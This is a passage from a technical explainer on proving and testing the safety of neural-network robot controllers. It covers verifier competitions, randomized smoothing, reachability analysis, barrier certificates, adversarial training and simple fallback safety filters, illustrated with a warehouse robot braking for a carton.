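Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues looked for proofs instead. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a specification. It can temporarily ignore the rule that links a ReLU's input to its output, then adjust the values until the rule holds again. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it this way five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived often determined which case applied to each of the others.

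The specifications covered whole regions of possible encounters, far more than a proof about readings close to the present one. One required that a network never report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Reluplex proved two specifications of this kind on all 42 networks it checked. Another limited the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

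Reluplex also found counterexamples to a third specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks checked, 35 violated it. The developers later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even for distant aircraft, so the fault lay in the specification.

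### How far verifiers have come

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool solved a problem by proving that the network met the specification or by finding a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%). It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

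Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and one of these tools, PyRAT, often needed less than two seconds. Better methods and faster hardware have contributed to this progress since 2017.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on several sets of problems. Where the time limit varied or the report gives only a total, it shows the average time available.

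| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 min (average) | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
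| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, was among the easiest, though some of its problems let the adversary change only one pixel. The vision transformers were much harder, despite being a tiny fraction of its size. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU. VLAs are built from transformers, and one VLA, π0.7, is more than 60,000 times as large as the transformers in the competition.

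The traffic-sign networks illustrate that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Two of the three recognised over 95% of German test signs, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 80% of the problems across all three, and no tool proved robustness for any problem.

The high score on indoor objects depends on very small camera movements. The competition report gives a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples. The camera on a moving warehouse robot would shake far more, so the score is less promising for robots than it looks.

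These shares do not estimate how many of a robot's everyday decisions a verifier could prove. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, made them harder by removing images that a basic method could already verify. For the transformers, it also removed images that a standard attack could break. The team proposed seven of the 24 sets in all, which may have favoured its tool, though the runner-up solved almost as many problems overall.

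An entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much it helps to split a problem into cases. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits. It solved 1,551 problems, less than half as many as α,β-CROWN. Some of the gap may be due to other refinements and to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Training a network for verification makes more of its decisions provable but makes it less accurate. The competition included networks trained with a method derived from the interval method. For small colour images and changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, one of these networks classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would be classified correctly under any such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly, and the proved share fell to 35%.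 A robot's developers would have to decide whether protection against larger changes is worth more errors on ordinary images.

Verifiers can contain bugs too. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one result and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, for 94. These penalties covered both wrong answers and missing counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but this only weakly supports ACT's result because the set's creators had already removed the images that were easy to attack. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

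Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but a robot's computer rounds after almost every operation. If the margin is very close to zero, rounding can change the decision. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is an alternative that doesn't require looking inside the network. It replaces the policy with a smoothed one, which makes many copies of the reading, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common decision. If one decision is very common among the copies, a small change to the reading cannot remove its majority.

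The noise comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network chooses to stop on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the smoothed policy will stop for every perturbation shorter than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. The formula holds even for the worst arrangement of stopping and driving readings that would give this p, in which a straight boundary separates the two.

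In the toy network, take σ = 0.2. The robot stops on a noisy copy if nearness stays above 0.2, except in extremely rare cases where brightness falls very low. Nearness is now 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above that limit, so p is about 0.933 and r = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. This equals the decision radius because the boundary near this reading is straight. If the boundary were curved, r would usually be smaller than the decision radius.

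In practice, the robot has to estimate p from a sample. If it stops on 933 of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least about 0.91 with 99% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.27. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a correct proof, but it covers every perturbation within the radius, including the worst one an adversary could choose.

Smoothing works on very large networks because it only has to run them, but it is slow because it runs them many times per decision. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image and ten decisions a second, the robot would have to run its network 10,000 times a second. The noise can also hide details that the policy needs. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, so it no longer holds if the robot goes back to making decisions from a single image without added noise.

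Smoothing can also fail to guarantee a decision against a faint change to a whole image. The radius limits the total length of a perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while ε limits the change to each pixel. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a length of 1. With σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.77 even if the network makes the same decision on 99.9% of noisy copies, so the guarantee would not cover this change.

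Some competition tools used another probabilistic method, conformal prediction, which estimates from sampled inputs where the network's outputs will probably fall. Ladner and colleagues report that it scales better to large networks and inputs. However, such guarantees generally apply to inputs drawn at random, and an adversary can choose a rare one.

### What the proof leaves out

An adversary can move the input outside the box. In the toy example, suppose someone covers the obstacle so that nearness falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This change of 0.4 is larger than the decision radius, and the robot drives on. Running the verifier on the new reading would not reveal the attack, because the altered reading has its own decision radius. The verifier would prove that the robot drives on for any change to that reading smaller than 0.1.

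A proof for a small ε does not cover printed signs or many of the other attacks described earlier, because they change some inputs by far more than ε. The proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed, so it no longer holds if an adversary changes them by flipping bits in the robot's memory. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can analyse limited changes to weights as well as inputs.

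A verifier can describe some larger image changes with a few numbers instead of a limit on every pixel. One set of competition problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. An image generator is placed in front of this controller, so the combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover large changes in the image, but only those the generator can produce. They would not cover a printed sign, for example, if the generator could not produce one.

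The specification may also be wrong or incomplete. Proving that a decision stays the same does not prove that it is right. At a nearness of 0.15, the toy robot drives on, and a verifier can prove that small changes will not make it stop. If a carton lying flat gives a reading of 0.15, the robot will consistently drive into flat cartons. To rule this out, engineers would have to specify which readings require a stop. They can do this for two inputs, but they cannot list every camera image that contains a carton.

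Finally, the proof covers only one decision. After the robot begins to brake, it has a new speed, position and reading, and the first proof may not cover them. Everett warns that errors in the bounds accumulate, because a loose bound on one action gives a loose bound on the next reading. To prove that the robot stops before it reaches the carton, a verifier has to account for how the robot moves as well as how it decides.

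## Can a proof cover the robot's behaviour over time?

A robot can make a series of robust decisions and still crash. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.6 metres to stop, but its policy brakes only when its distance reading falls below 0.5 metres. At 0.8 metres from the carton it drives on, and a verifier can prove that no sensor error smaller than 0.3 metres would change that decision. At 0.4 metres it brakes, and no error smaller than 0.1 metres would change that decision either. The robot still hits the carton, because it started braking less than 0.6 metres away.

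A fragile decision, however, can be harmless. Any policy that sometimes stops and sometimes drives on has a boundary between the two, and near that boundary a tiny error can change the decision. No such policy can be robust everywhere, but it can be safe if the robot avoids the carton whichever decision it makes near the boundary.

To prove this, a verifier analyses the closed loop as a whole:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), π( x(t) + e(t) ) ), with |e(t)| ≤ ε

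Here x is the state (such as position and speed), π is the policy, f is the model of motion and e is the sensor error. The adversary can choose a new error at every step, so the proof must cover every starting state in a given set and every sequence of errors.

### Propagating sets of states

The reachable set contains all the states a system can get into from a given set of starting states. Set propagation calculates it one step at a time:

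R(t+1) = { f( x, π(x + e) ) : x in R(t), |e| ≤ ε }

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover. Tools can rarely calculate the sets exactly, so they calculate larger ones that are certain to contain them. If the larger sets stay clear of the carton, the robot cannot hit it during that period. If any of them touches the carton, the robot may or may not be able to hit the carton.

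Take a simplified robot that brakes gradually. It sets its speed every 0.4 seconds, using a policy with a single ReLU unit:

speed = ReLU(reading − 0.3)

The robot starts between 1.7 and 1.9 metres from a carton, and an adversary can shift each distance reading by up to 10 centimetres. At a reading of 1.8 metres, the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second. It slows as it gets closer and is meant to stop 30 centimetres short of the carton.

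Interval bounds are the simplest way to propagate this set. In the first step, the reading lies between 1.6 and 2.0 metres, so the speed lies between 1.3 and 1.7 metres per second, and the robot moves between 0.52 and 0.68 metres. The lower bound on the new distance is the shortest starting distance minus the longest move, 1.70 − 0.68 = 1.02 metres, and the upper bound is the longest starting distance minus the shortest move, 1.90 − 0.52 = 1.38 metres.

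The second step starts from this new range. The reading now lies between 0.92 and 1.48 metres, the speed between 0.62 and 1.18 metres per second, and the move between 0.25 and 0.47 metres. That puts the robot between 0.55 and 1.13 metres from the carton.

These ranges are too wide. Interval bounds combine the shortest distance with the longest move, but a robot that is closer gets a lower reading and moves more slowly. For this policy the true new distance is 0.6 × distance − 0.4 × error + 0.12, which gives much narrower ranges:

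| Time | True distance to carton (m) | Interval bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.70 to 1.90 | 1.70 to 1.90 |
| 0.4 s | 1.10 to 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| 0.8 s | 0.74 to 0.94 | 0.55 to 1.13 |
| 1.2 s | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.18 to 1.07 |
| 1.6 s | 0.39 to 0.59 | −0.17 to 1.07 |

The true range stays 20 centimetres wide. After four steps, the calculated range is about six times as wide and includes negative distances, which would mean a collision. The proof fails even though the robot is still at least 39 centimetres away.

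With more than one state variable, boxes cause a further loss of precision, called the wrapping effect. If the motion turns a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 41% longer. After ten such turns, each followed by fitting a new upright square, the sides are 32 times as long as they should be. Manganaris and colleagues describe how early tools had this problem and later ones replaced boxes with better-fitting shapes, such as polytopes, or with polynomials that express how the output depends on the starting state. A tool can also cut the starting set into small pieces and propagate each one, but this takes more computing time.

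Manganaris and colleagues note that set propagation also needs a highly accurate model f, usually one without randomness, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated it on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. If the warehouse floor is wet and the real robot slides further than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance, which might be wind, a slippery floor or an adversary. It works backwards from failure to find the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

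The method starts with a function l(x), such as the distance to the carton, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system reaches between time t and the end of the period if both sides play as well as they can. A positive value means the controller can avoid failure.

The gradual braking robot has a fixed policy, so only the opponent chooses. Suppose the robot is exactly 1.8 metres away. With no steps left, the value is 1.8 metres. With one step left, the opponent's best choice is to add 10 centimetres to the reading, which makes the robot drive faster and end up 1.16 metres away. With two steps left, the value is 0.776 metres. All three values are positive, so the robot cannot hit the carton within those two steps.

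For continuous time, the value solves a differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x) at the final time T

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and f is the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V points towards safer states. The controller picks the u that moves the system furthest in that direction, and the worst-case disturbance is the d that most opposes this motion. The second term in the first equation keeps V from exceeding l, so V also accounts for failures before the final time.

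The standard version assumes that the controller knows the true state, which is not the case if someone is manipulating the sensors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2026), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, deal with this by fixing the policy and giving the opponent control of the sensor error e as well:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f( x, π(x + e), d )

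For a simple policy, they solve this minimum exactly. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the policy could give under any allowed error, then let the opponent choose any command within those bounds. The result can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on a simulated rover inspired by a NASA concept for driving on the moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the possible error grows by 10 centimetres per second in each direction. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. They calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark from each state without risking a collision, and used this to make a rule for switching on the lights. Under this rule, the lights came on slightly earlier with a neural network than with the conventional controller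 it had learned to imitate.

Random testing missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method had found for the conventional controller, even though the team simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from every state on a grid.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a rover with a single obstacle. Both methods calculated the states from which a collision was possible. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds, which fits the growth in the braking example. Lin's team chose the settings for NNV, including a new box at every step, and NNV's developers might have got tighter results with different settings.

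The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. With time as a fourth axis and 100 points along each axis, the grid has 100 million points. A graphics processor took about 30 minutes to bound the network's commands on this grid and 20 seconds to solve the equation. An aircraft model with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points at the same resolution, even without time. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that instead train a neural network to approximate V. These methods can handle more variables, but the approximation may be wrong and would need its own proof.

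### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function that proves something about a system without anyone having to follow its trajectories. A barrier certificate B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after one more step, for every allowed sensor error.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

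For the gradual braking robot, B = 0.2 − distance works. It is negative at the start and positive at the carton, where the distance is zero. If the robot is at least 0.2 metres away, then even with the worst error it will be at least 0.6 × distance + 0.08 metres away after one step, which is again at least 0.2 metres. The robot therefore never gets closer than 0.2 metres to the carton. This calculation covers all future time, whereas set propagation with interval bounds failed after 1.6 seconds.

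A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles where it should. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. If the braking robot has an exact sensor and starts beyond its 30-centimetre mark, distance − 0.3 (in metres) is such a function, because each step reduces the robot's distance from the mark by 40%. If the sensor is off by up to 10 centimetres, the robot may settle anywhere between 20 and 40 centimetres from the carton.

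Finding a certificate is the hard part. There is no simple way to derive one from a neural network policy, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues explain that training penalises this network for violating the conditions on a sample of trajectories. Training this way does not show that the conditions hold between the samples, and the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a valid certificate.

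A learned certificate therefore needs its own verification. A solver searches the whole set of states for one that violates a condition. If it finds one, the designers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. Suppose training produces B = 0.5 − distance, which amounts to a claim that the robot never gets closer than half a metre. The solver could return a state with a distance of 0.5 metres and an error of +0.1 metres. From there, the robot would drive at 0.3 metres per second and end up 0.38 metres away, where B is positive. Further training might produce B = 0.2 − distance, which passes.

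Checking a certificate considers only one step of the system, so errors don't accumulate as they do in set propagation. Training can use recorded trajectories instead of an explicit model, but the solver still needs a formula for the motion to prove the third condition. A failed search is inconclusive because a valid certificate may still exist. Certificates cover fewer kinds of specification, mainly staying within a safe region or settling at a goal.

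### Cameras

A distance reading close to 1.8 metres lies in a range of numbers, but no simple formula describes all the images a camera might take from about that distance. Giving each pixel its own range is a poor substitute. If the robot moves two centimetres, a pixel on the edge of the carton may change from dark brown to the white of the floor. Ranges that cover both images must let that pixel take any value in between, and the same applies along every other edge. They therefore allow vast numbers of images that the camera could never take, and a proof may fail because of one of them.

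In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) get a tighter set by working out how each object in the picture moves. They tested this on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. In Acrobot, each link has its own mask, which marks that link's pixels. The first link rotates around a fixed point, while the second rotates and moves with the end of the first.

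For every pixel of every object, an existing tool called DeepG then calculates two linear bounds that depend on the angle θ:

w₁ × θ + b₁ ≤ pixel value ≤ w₂ × θ + b₂

The method layers the objects over the background to get bounds for the whole image, then uses linear bound propagation to find limits on the policy's command. Combining these limits with a model of the motion gives a box that contains the next state. The calculation then repeats from that box, so the reachable set accounts for every image the camera could take along the way.

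The policies were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images for one step took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the pole and 26 for Acrobot. The sets were useful for several steps but became looser with time, most of all for Acrobot's second link. Estornell and colleagues also found looser bounds with larger images, but they had trained a separate policy for each image size, so the policies for larger images may have been harder to bound.

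The experiments measured how tightly the sets fitted, but did not prove that a robot meets a safety specification. The method also requires a scene that contains only known objects moving in known ways, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard in a warehouse. An adversary could violate this requirement by putting up a sign that the calculation doesn't include.

Lin and colleagues avoid images by limiting how wrong the network's estimate can be. In their other case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline.

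The team measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then calculated whether the aircraft could leave the runway within 20 seconds if every error were as bad as the chosen bounds allowed. They proved that it could not for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. For slightly wider bounds, covering 99.7%, the proof failed, and the calculation produced a sequence of errors that would take the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the steering formula stayed safe with the 99.7% bounds. Each calculation took no more than two seconds.

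The proof is weakest where it turns test errors into a guarantee. About 3 in 1,000 test errors were larger than the proof allows for, and nothing in the proof limits the errors on new images. A single large error would probably do little harm, because the proof assumes the largest allowed error at every moment. But an adversary who manipulates the camera image could cause errors far larger than any in the test data and sustain them for the whole 20 seconds.

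### The least noise that causes a failure

Engineers may also want to know how much sensor noise a controller can tolerate before it fails. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a tree search can find this limit. The tree starts from one state and has a branch for each action the controller might take. For each branch, a verifier computes the least noise that would make the controller choose that action. This is zero for the action it would choose without noise.

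The search always extends the branch that needs the least noise, where the noise a branch needs is the largest amount at any of its steps. Suppose every trajectory without noise is safe, and the branch that needs the next least requires noise of 0.4% of the sensor's range at one step. The search follows that branch next, and turns to one that needs 0.5% only when no branch that needs less remains. When it first reaches an unsafe state, it has already ruled out every trajectory that needs less noise. The result is both an attack and a proof that no weaker attack works from that starting state within the given number of steps.

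Researchers applied this search to four simulated systems. The first was a version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. They searched backwards from collisions and found one that needed noise of only 0.63% of each position reading's range, or about 2.3 degrees for an angle. In the second, where an aircraft has to join another in formation, the smallest noise that caused a collision from 16 starting positions was 7.1%. The third was a lunar lander, which crashed from many starting states without any noise.

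The fourth, a pole balanced on a cart, was used to test other attacks. From 50 starts, noise of 1.6% was enough to make the controller fail. An attack that trains a second network to mislead the controller first succeeded at 1.65%, but needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two simpler attacks never succeeded below 13%, so testing with only those two would have made the controller seem about eight times as robust as it was.

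Noise at a single step never caused a failure in any of the four systems. Most failures in ACAS Xu and the formation task needed noise at more than three quarters of the steps, so a proof about one decision would give little information about them.

The guarantee is limited because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the researchers stopped searching after 15 steps in the pole task. To compare many starting states, they had to sample them, so a weaker attack might succeed from a state they did not try. The method also does not apply directly to a policy that outputs a continuous steering angle.

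### What verification tools can solve

Since 2019, developers of closed-loop verification tools have tried them on shared problems in a yearly event called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, though not every tool was run on every benchmark. All four tools propagate sets. Each benchmark has a formula for the motion, with 2 to 12 state variables, a neural network controller, a set of starting states and a specification.

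At least one tool settled each of ten benchmarks, either by proving the specification or by finding a violation. These are some of the easier and harder ones:

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it |
| Same robot, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
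| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

Benchmarks with more state variables were not always harder. CORA needed 33 seconds for the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, while the pole and the spacecraft were harder with only 4 each. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over 10 seconds must cover 500 steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the bounds loosen at each step.

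For the spacecraft, they blame the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft through squares and square roots. The margin is also thin. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the highest starting speed is less than one centimetre per second below the limit, so even slightly loose bounds on the speed exceed it. JuliaReach could prove the specification when its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

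For the robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took almost seven minutes to verify a network trained the standard way, on single states, but just over two seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states. Developers who want a proof may gain more from training the policy differently than from waiting for a faster tool.

Timing assumptions can also change the verification result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the specification for a single pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which can only model a controller that updates continuously, found a violation with the same network. For a real robot, engineers would need to know how often the computer updates the command and whether any updates are late.

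Progress on these problems has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks, with NNV as a fifth tool. In 2026 the four remaining tools solved essentially the same problems as the year before, though JuliaReach became much faster on some of them, with its time for one double pendulum problem falling from 40 minutes to 14.

The benchmarks are also easier to verify than a robot under attack, because their controllers receive the true state. A proof therefore covers every starting state in the set but does not cover manipulated sensors. Adding a sensor error, as in the braking example, would widen the sets at every step.

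### Transformer and diffusion policies

No controller in the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The network used to compare Lin and colleagues' method with NNV has about 17,000 parameters, while the VLA π0.7 has about 5 billion. Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Manganaris and colleagues point out that many tools assume simple layered networks with units such as ReLU, whereas recent robot policies use transformers and diffusion models.

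A transformer computes how much weight to give each part of its input by multiplying numbers that depend on that input. Bounds on products loosen quickly. For example, squaring a number between −1 and 1 gives a result between 0 and 1, but interval bounds that treat the two factors as unrelated allow anything from −1 to 1. A large transformer repeats such products across many layers.

A diffusion policy runs its network several times to refine random noise into one action, so the bounds can loosen within a single decision, as they do from step to step in the braking example. With ten runs per decision and ten decisions a second, a proof covering five seconds would have to follow 500 runs of the network. It would also have to cover every possible starting noise, or give only a probability of safety.

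Manganaris and colleagues cite early attempts to apply reachability analysis to such models, and the CROWN-Reach paper says that its method for bounding controllers can handle general network designs. Even with tight bounds on the policy, a verifier would still need the model of motion, f. For a braking robot, f is a line of arithmetic, but for a VLA told to clean up a kitchen, it would have to describe how plates slide, cloths fold and water spills, as well as what the cameras would show each time.

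## What can be checked when a model is too large to prove safe?

Verifiers can't yet prove much about a VLA with billions of parameters. Engineers can still measure how often it fails, train it against attacks, let a simpler controller overrule it, or have another program check its actions before the robot carries them out. How much these measures guarantee depends heavily on whether the robot faces an adversary or only problems that arise by chance.

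### Counting failures

Suppose engineers drive the warehouse robot towards a carton 300 times and it stops every time. If it really fails in a share p of such runs, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this chance is only 4.9%, and at higher failure rates it is smaller still. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is:

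p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The size of the network makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the number of trials and failures. But a bound of one failure in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% bound allows 12 collisions a day if a dozen robots each meet 100 cartons a day.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Ten runs with the same carton in the same light may provide little more evidence than one run. The engineers also have to fix the number of trials in advance. A robot that fails 1% of the time passes a 300-run test only 4.9% of the time, but if the engineers repeat the test up to 20 times, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. If they retrain the policy, they need a new set of trials.

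A test also needs a definition of failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and reports that, where benchmarks check safety separately from task success, the policies that complete more tasks are not safer. The check can also be wrong. Provael, a tool that counts successful attacks in simulation, recorded a successful attack in 2 of 50 runs in which nobody had attacked the robot. Good records help others judge what a test covered. The software in *Inspect Robots* (2026) saves the set-up of each trial, every observation the policy received, every action it generated and the reason the trial ended.

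None of this bounds the failure rate on inputs that an adversary chooses. Suppose a printed sign makes the robot drive on, and appears by chance in one run in a million. The 300 trials would almost certainly miss it, and the 1% bound would still be true, but an adversary who prints the sign can make the robot fail every time. Engineers could run 300 trials with signs drawn at random from a collection of known attacks, but the resulting bound would not cover a sign designed later.

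### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training itself. With x for a recorded input, a for the recorded action and θ for the weights of the policy π, it looks for the weights that solve:

min over θ of the average over (x, a) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( π(x + δ), a ) ]

L measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. The inner part, an attack, searches for the perturbation δ that increases this error most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that attack, and the two steps alternate many times. Because the attack usually takes only a few steps in a promising direction, it can miss the worst perturbation, so the trained policy has no guarantee.

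Adversarial training can also make a robot perform worse when nobody is attacking it. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) found that it introduced new errors into robot control, some brief, some constant, and some that appeared only under particular conditions. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner and colleagues, 2022), tested newer training methods on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods helped a little, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

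The warehouse robot shows how such errors can arise. Suppose that in its recordings it stops at 1.8 metres from a carton and drives on at 2.2 metres, and that ε is 0.3 metres. Adversarial training then teaches the network to stop at every reading from 1.5 to 2.1 metres and to drive on at every reading from 1.9 to 2.5 metres. These targets conflict between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and the network will apply whatever compromise it learns there even when no adversary is present.

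*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies adversarial training only to the visual encoder, the part that turns images into numbers for the rest of the model. The procedure adjusts a patch to disrupt the encoder, then trains the encoder to resist it. It periodically restarts from a random patch, presumably so that the encoder does not learn to resist just one. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole model, but it does not address attacks on the instruction or the stored weights.

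Another approach filters the policy's inputs without changing the policy. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested this in a driving simulation where the policy's input was 25 numbers. They passed each attacked input through three filters and averaged the results. One filter added random noise, and the other two rebuilt the input from patterns in ordinary driving. On a highway, the attack raised the collision rate from 3% to 50%, and the filters lowered it to 9%. In a merging task, the filters lowered the collision rate under attack from 69% to 2%.

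However, the attack used the perturbation that would most affect the policy without the filters. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, would have searched for a perturbation that still worked after filtering. The filters may be much less effective against such an attack.

*CertVLA* (2026) makes a stronger claim about patches. It runs the VLA repeatedly with different parts of the image masked and checks whether the resulting actions agree. If a mask covers the whole patch, the patch cannot influence that run. When the actions agree closely enough, the method can certify the action, however the adversary designed the patch. The paper notes that certified agreement does not imply the robot will complete its task. The VLA could output the same wrong action under every mask. The repeated runs also make the method slow.

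### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can sometimes prove that a robot is safe without proving anything about its network. They can add a safety filter, a small program that checks each command and switches to a simple fallback controller when the network's command could lead to an accident. They then have to verify only the filter and the fallback.

For the warehouse robot, the fallback could be full braking. The robot needs 0.6 metres to stop and, at its top speed, travels 0.15 metres between decisions. If the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, the filter can calculate a margin:

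margin = reading − 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.6

The network controls the robot while the margin is at least zero. At a reading of 1.8 metres, the margin is 0.95, and the filter allows any command from the network. At 0.9 metres, the margin is 0.05, so the network keeps control for one more step. The next reading might be 0.75 metres, which gives a margin of −0.1, and the filter brakes. The carton could then be as close as 0.65 metres, but the robot needs only 0.6 metres to stop.

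At every step where the filter lets the network act, the robot will still be able to stop afterwards, even if the network drives at full speed towards the carton. This reasoning, which is also used in barrier certificates, holds for a network of any size, including one with a backdoor or flipped bits, as long as the adversary cannot alter the filter. Knowing the rule does not help an adversary who can shift the reading by at most 0.1 metres, because the margin allows for an error that large.

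Wan and colleagues describe versions for more complicated movements. Reachability-based trajectory design calculates the reachable set for each path in a family in advance. Every path ends in a stop, so a robot that finds no safe new path can finish the previous one. Another system monitors a robot arm working beside a person and allows an action only if the arm can stop before the person could come within its range. In simulation, this also improved the policy the arm learned, because serious collisions no longer cut its practice runs short.

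Like the earlier proofs about motion, these guarantees fail if the real robot slides further than the model allows. Stopping is also dangerous for some robots, such as a drone in flight. Filters that rely on a learned certificate need a separate proof of that certificate. Wan and colleagues found that this proof was missing from the experiments on one prominent filter.

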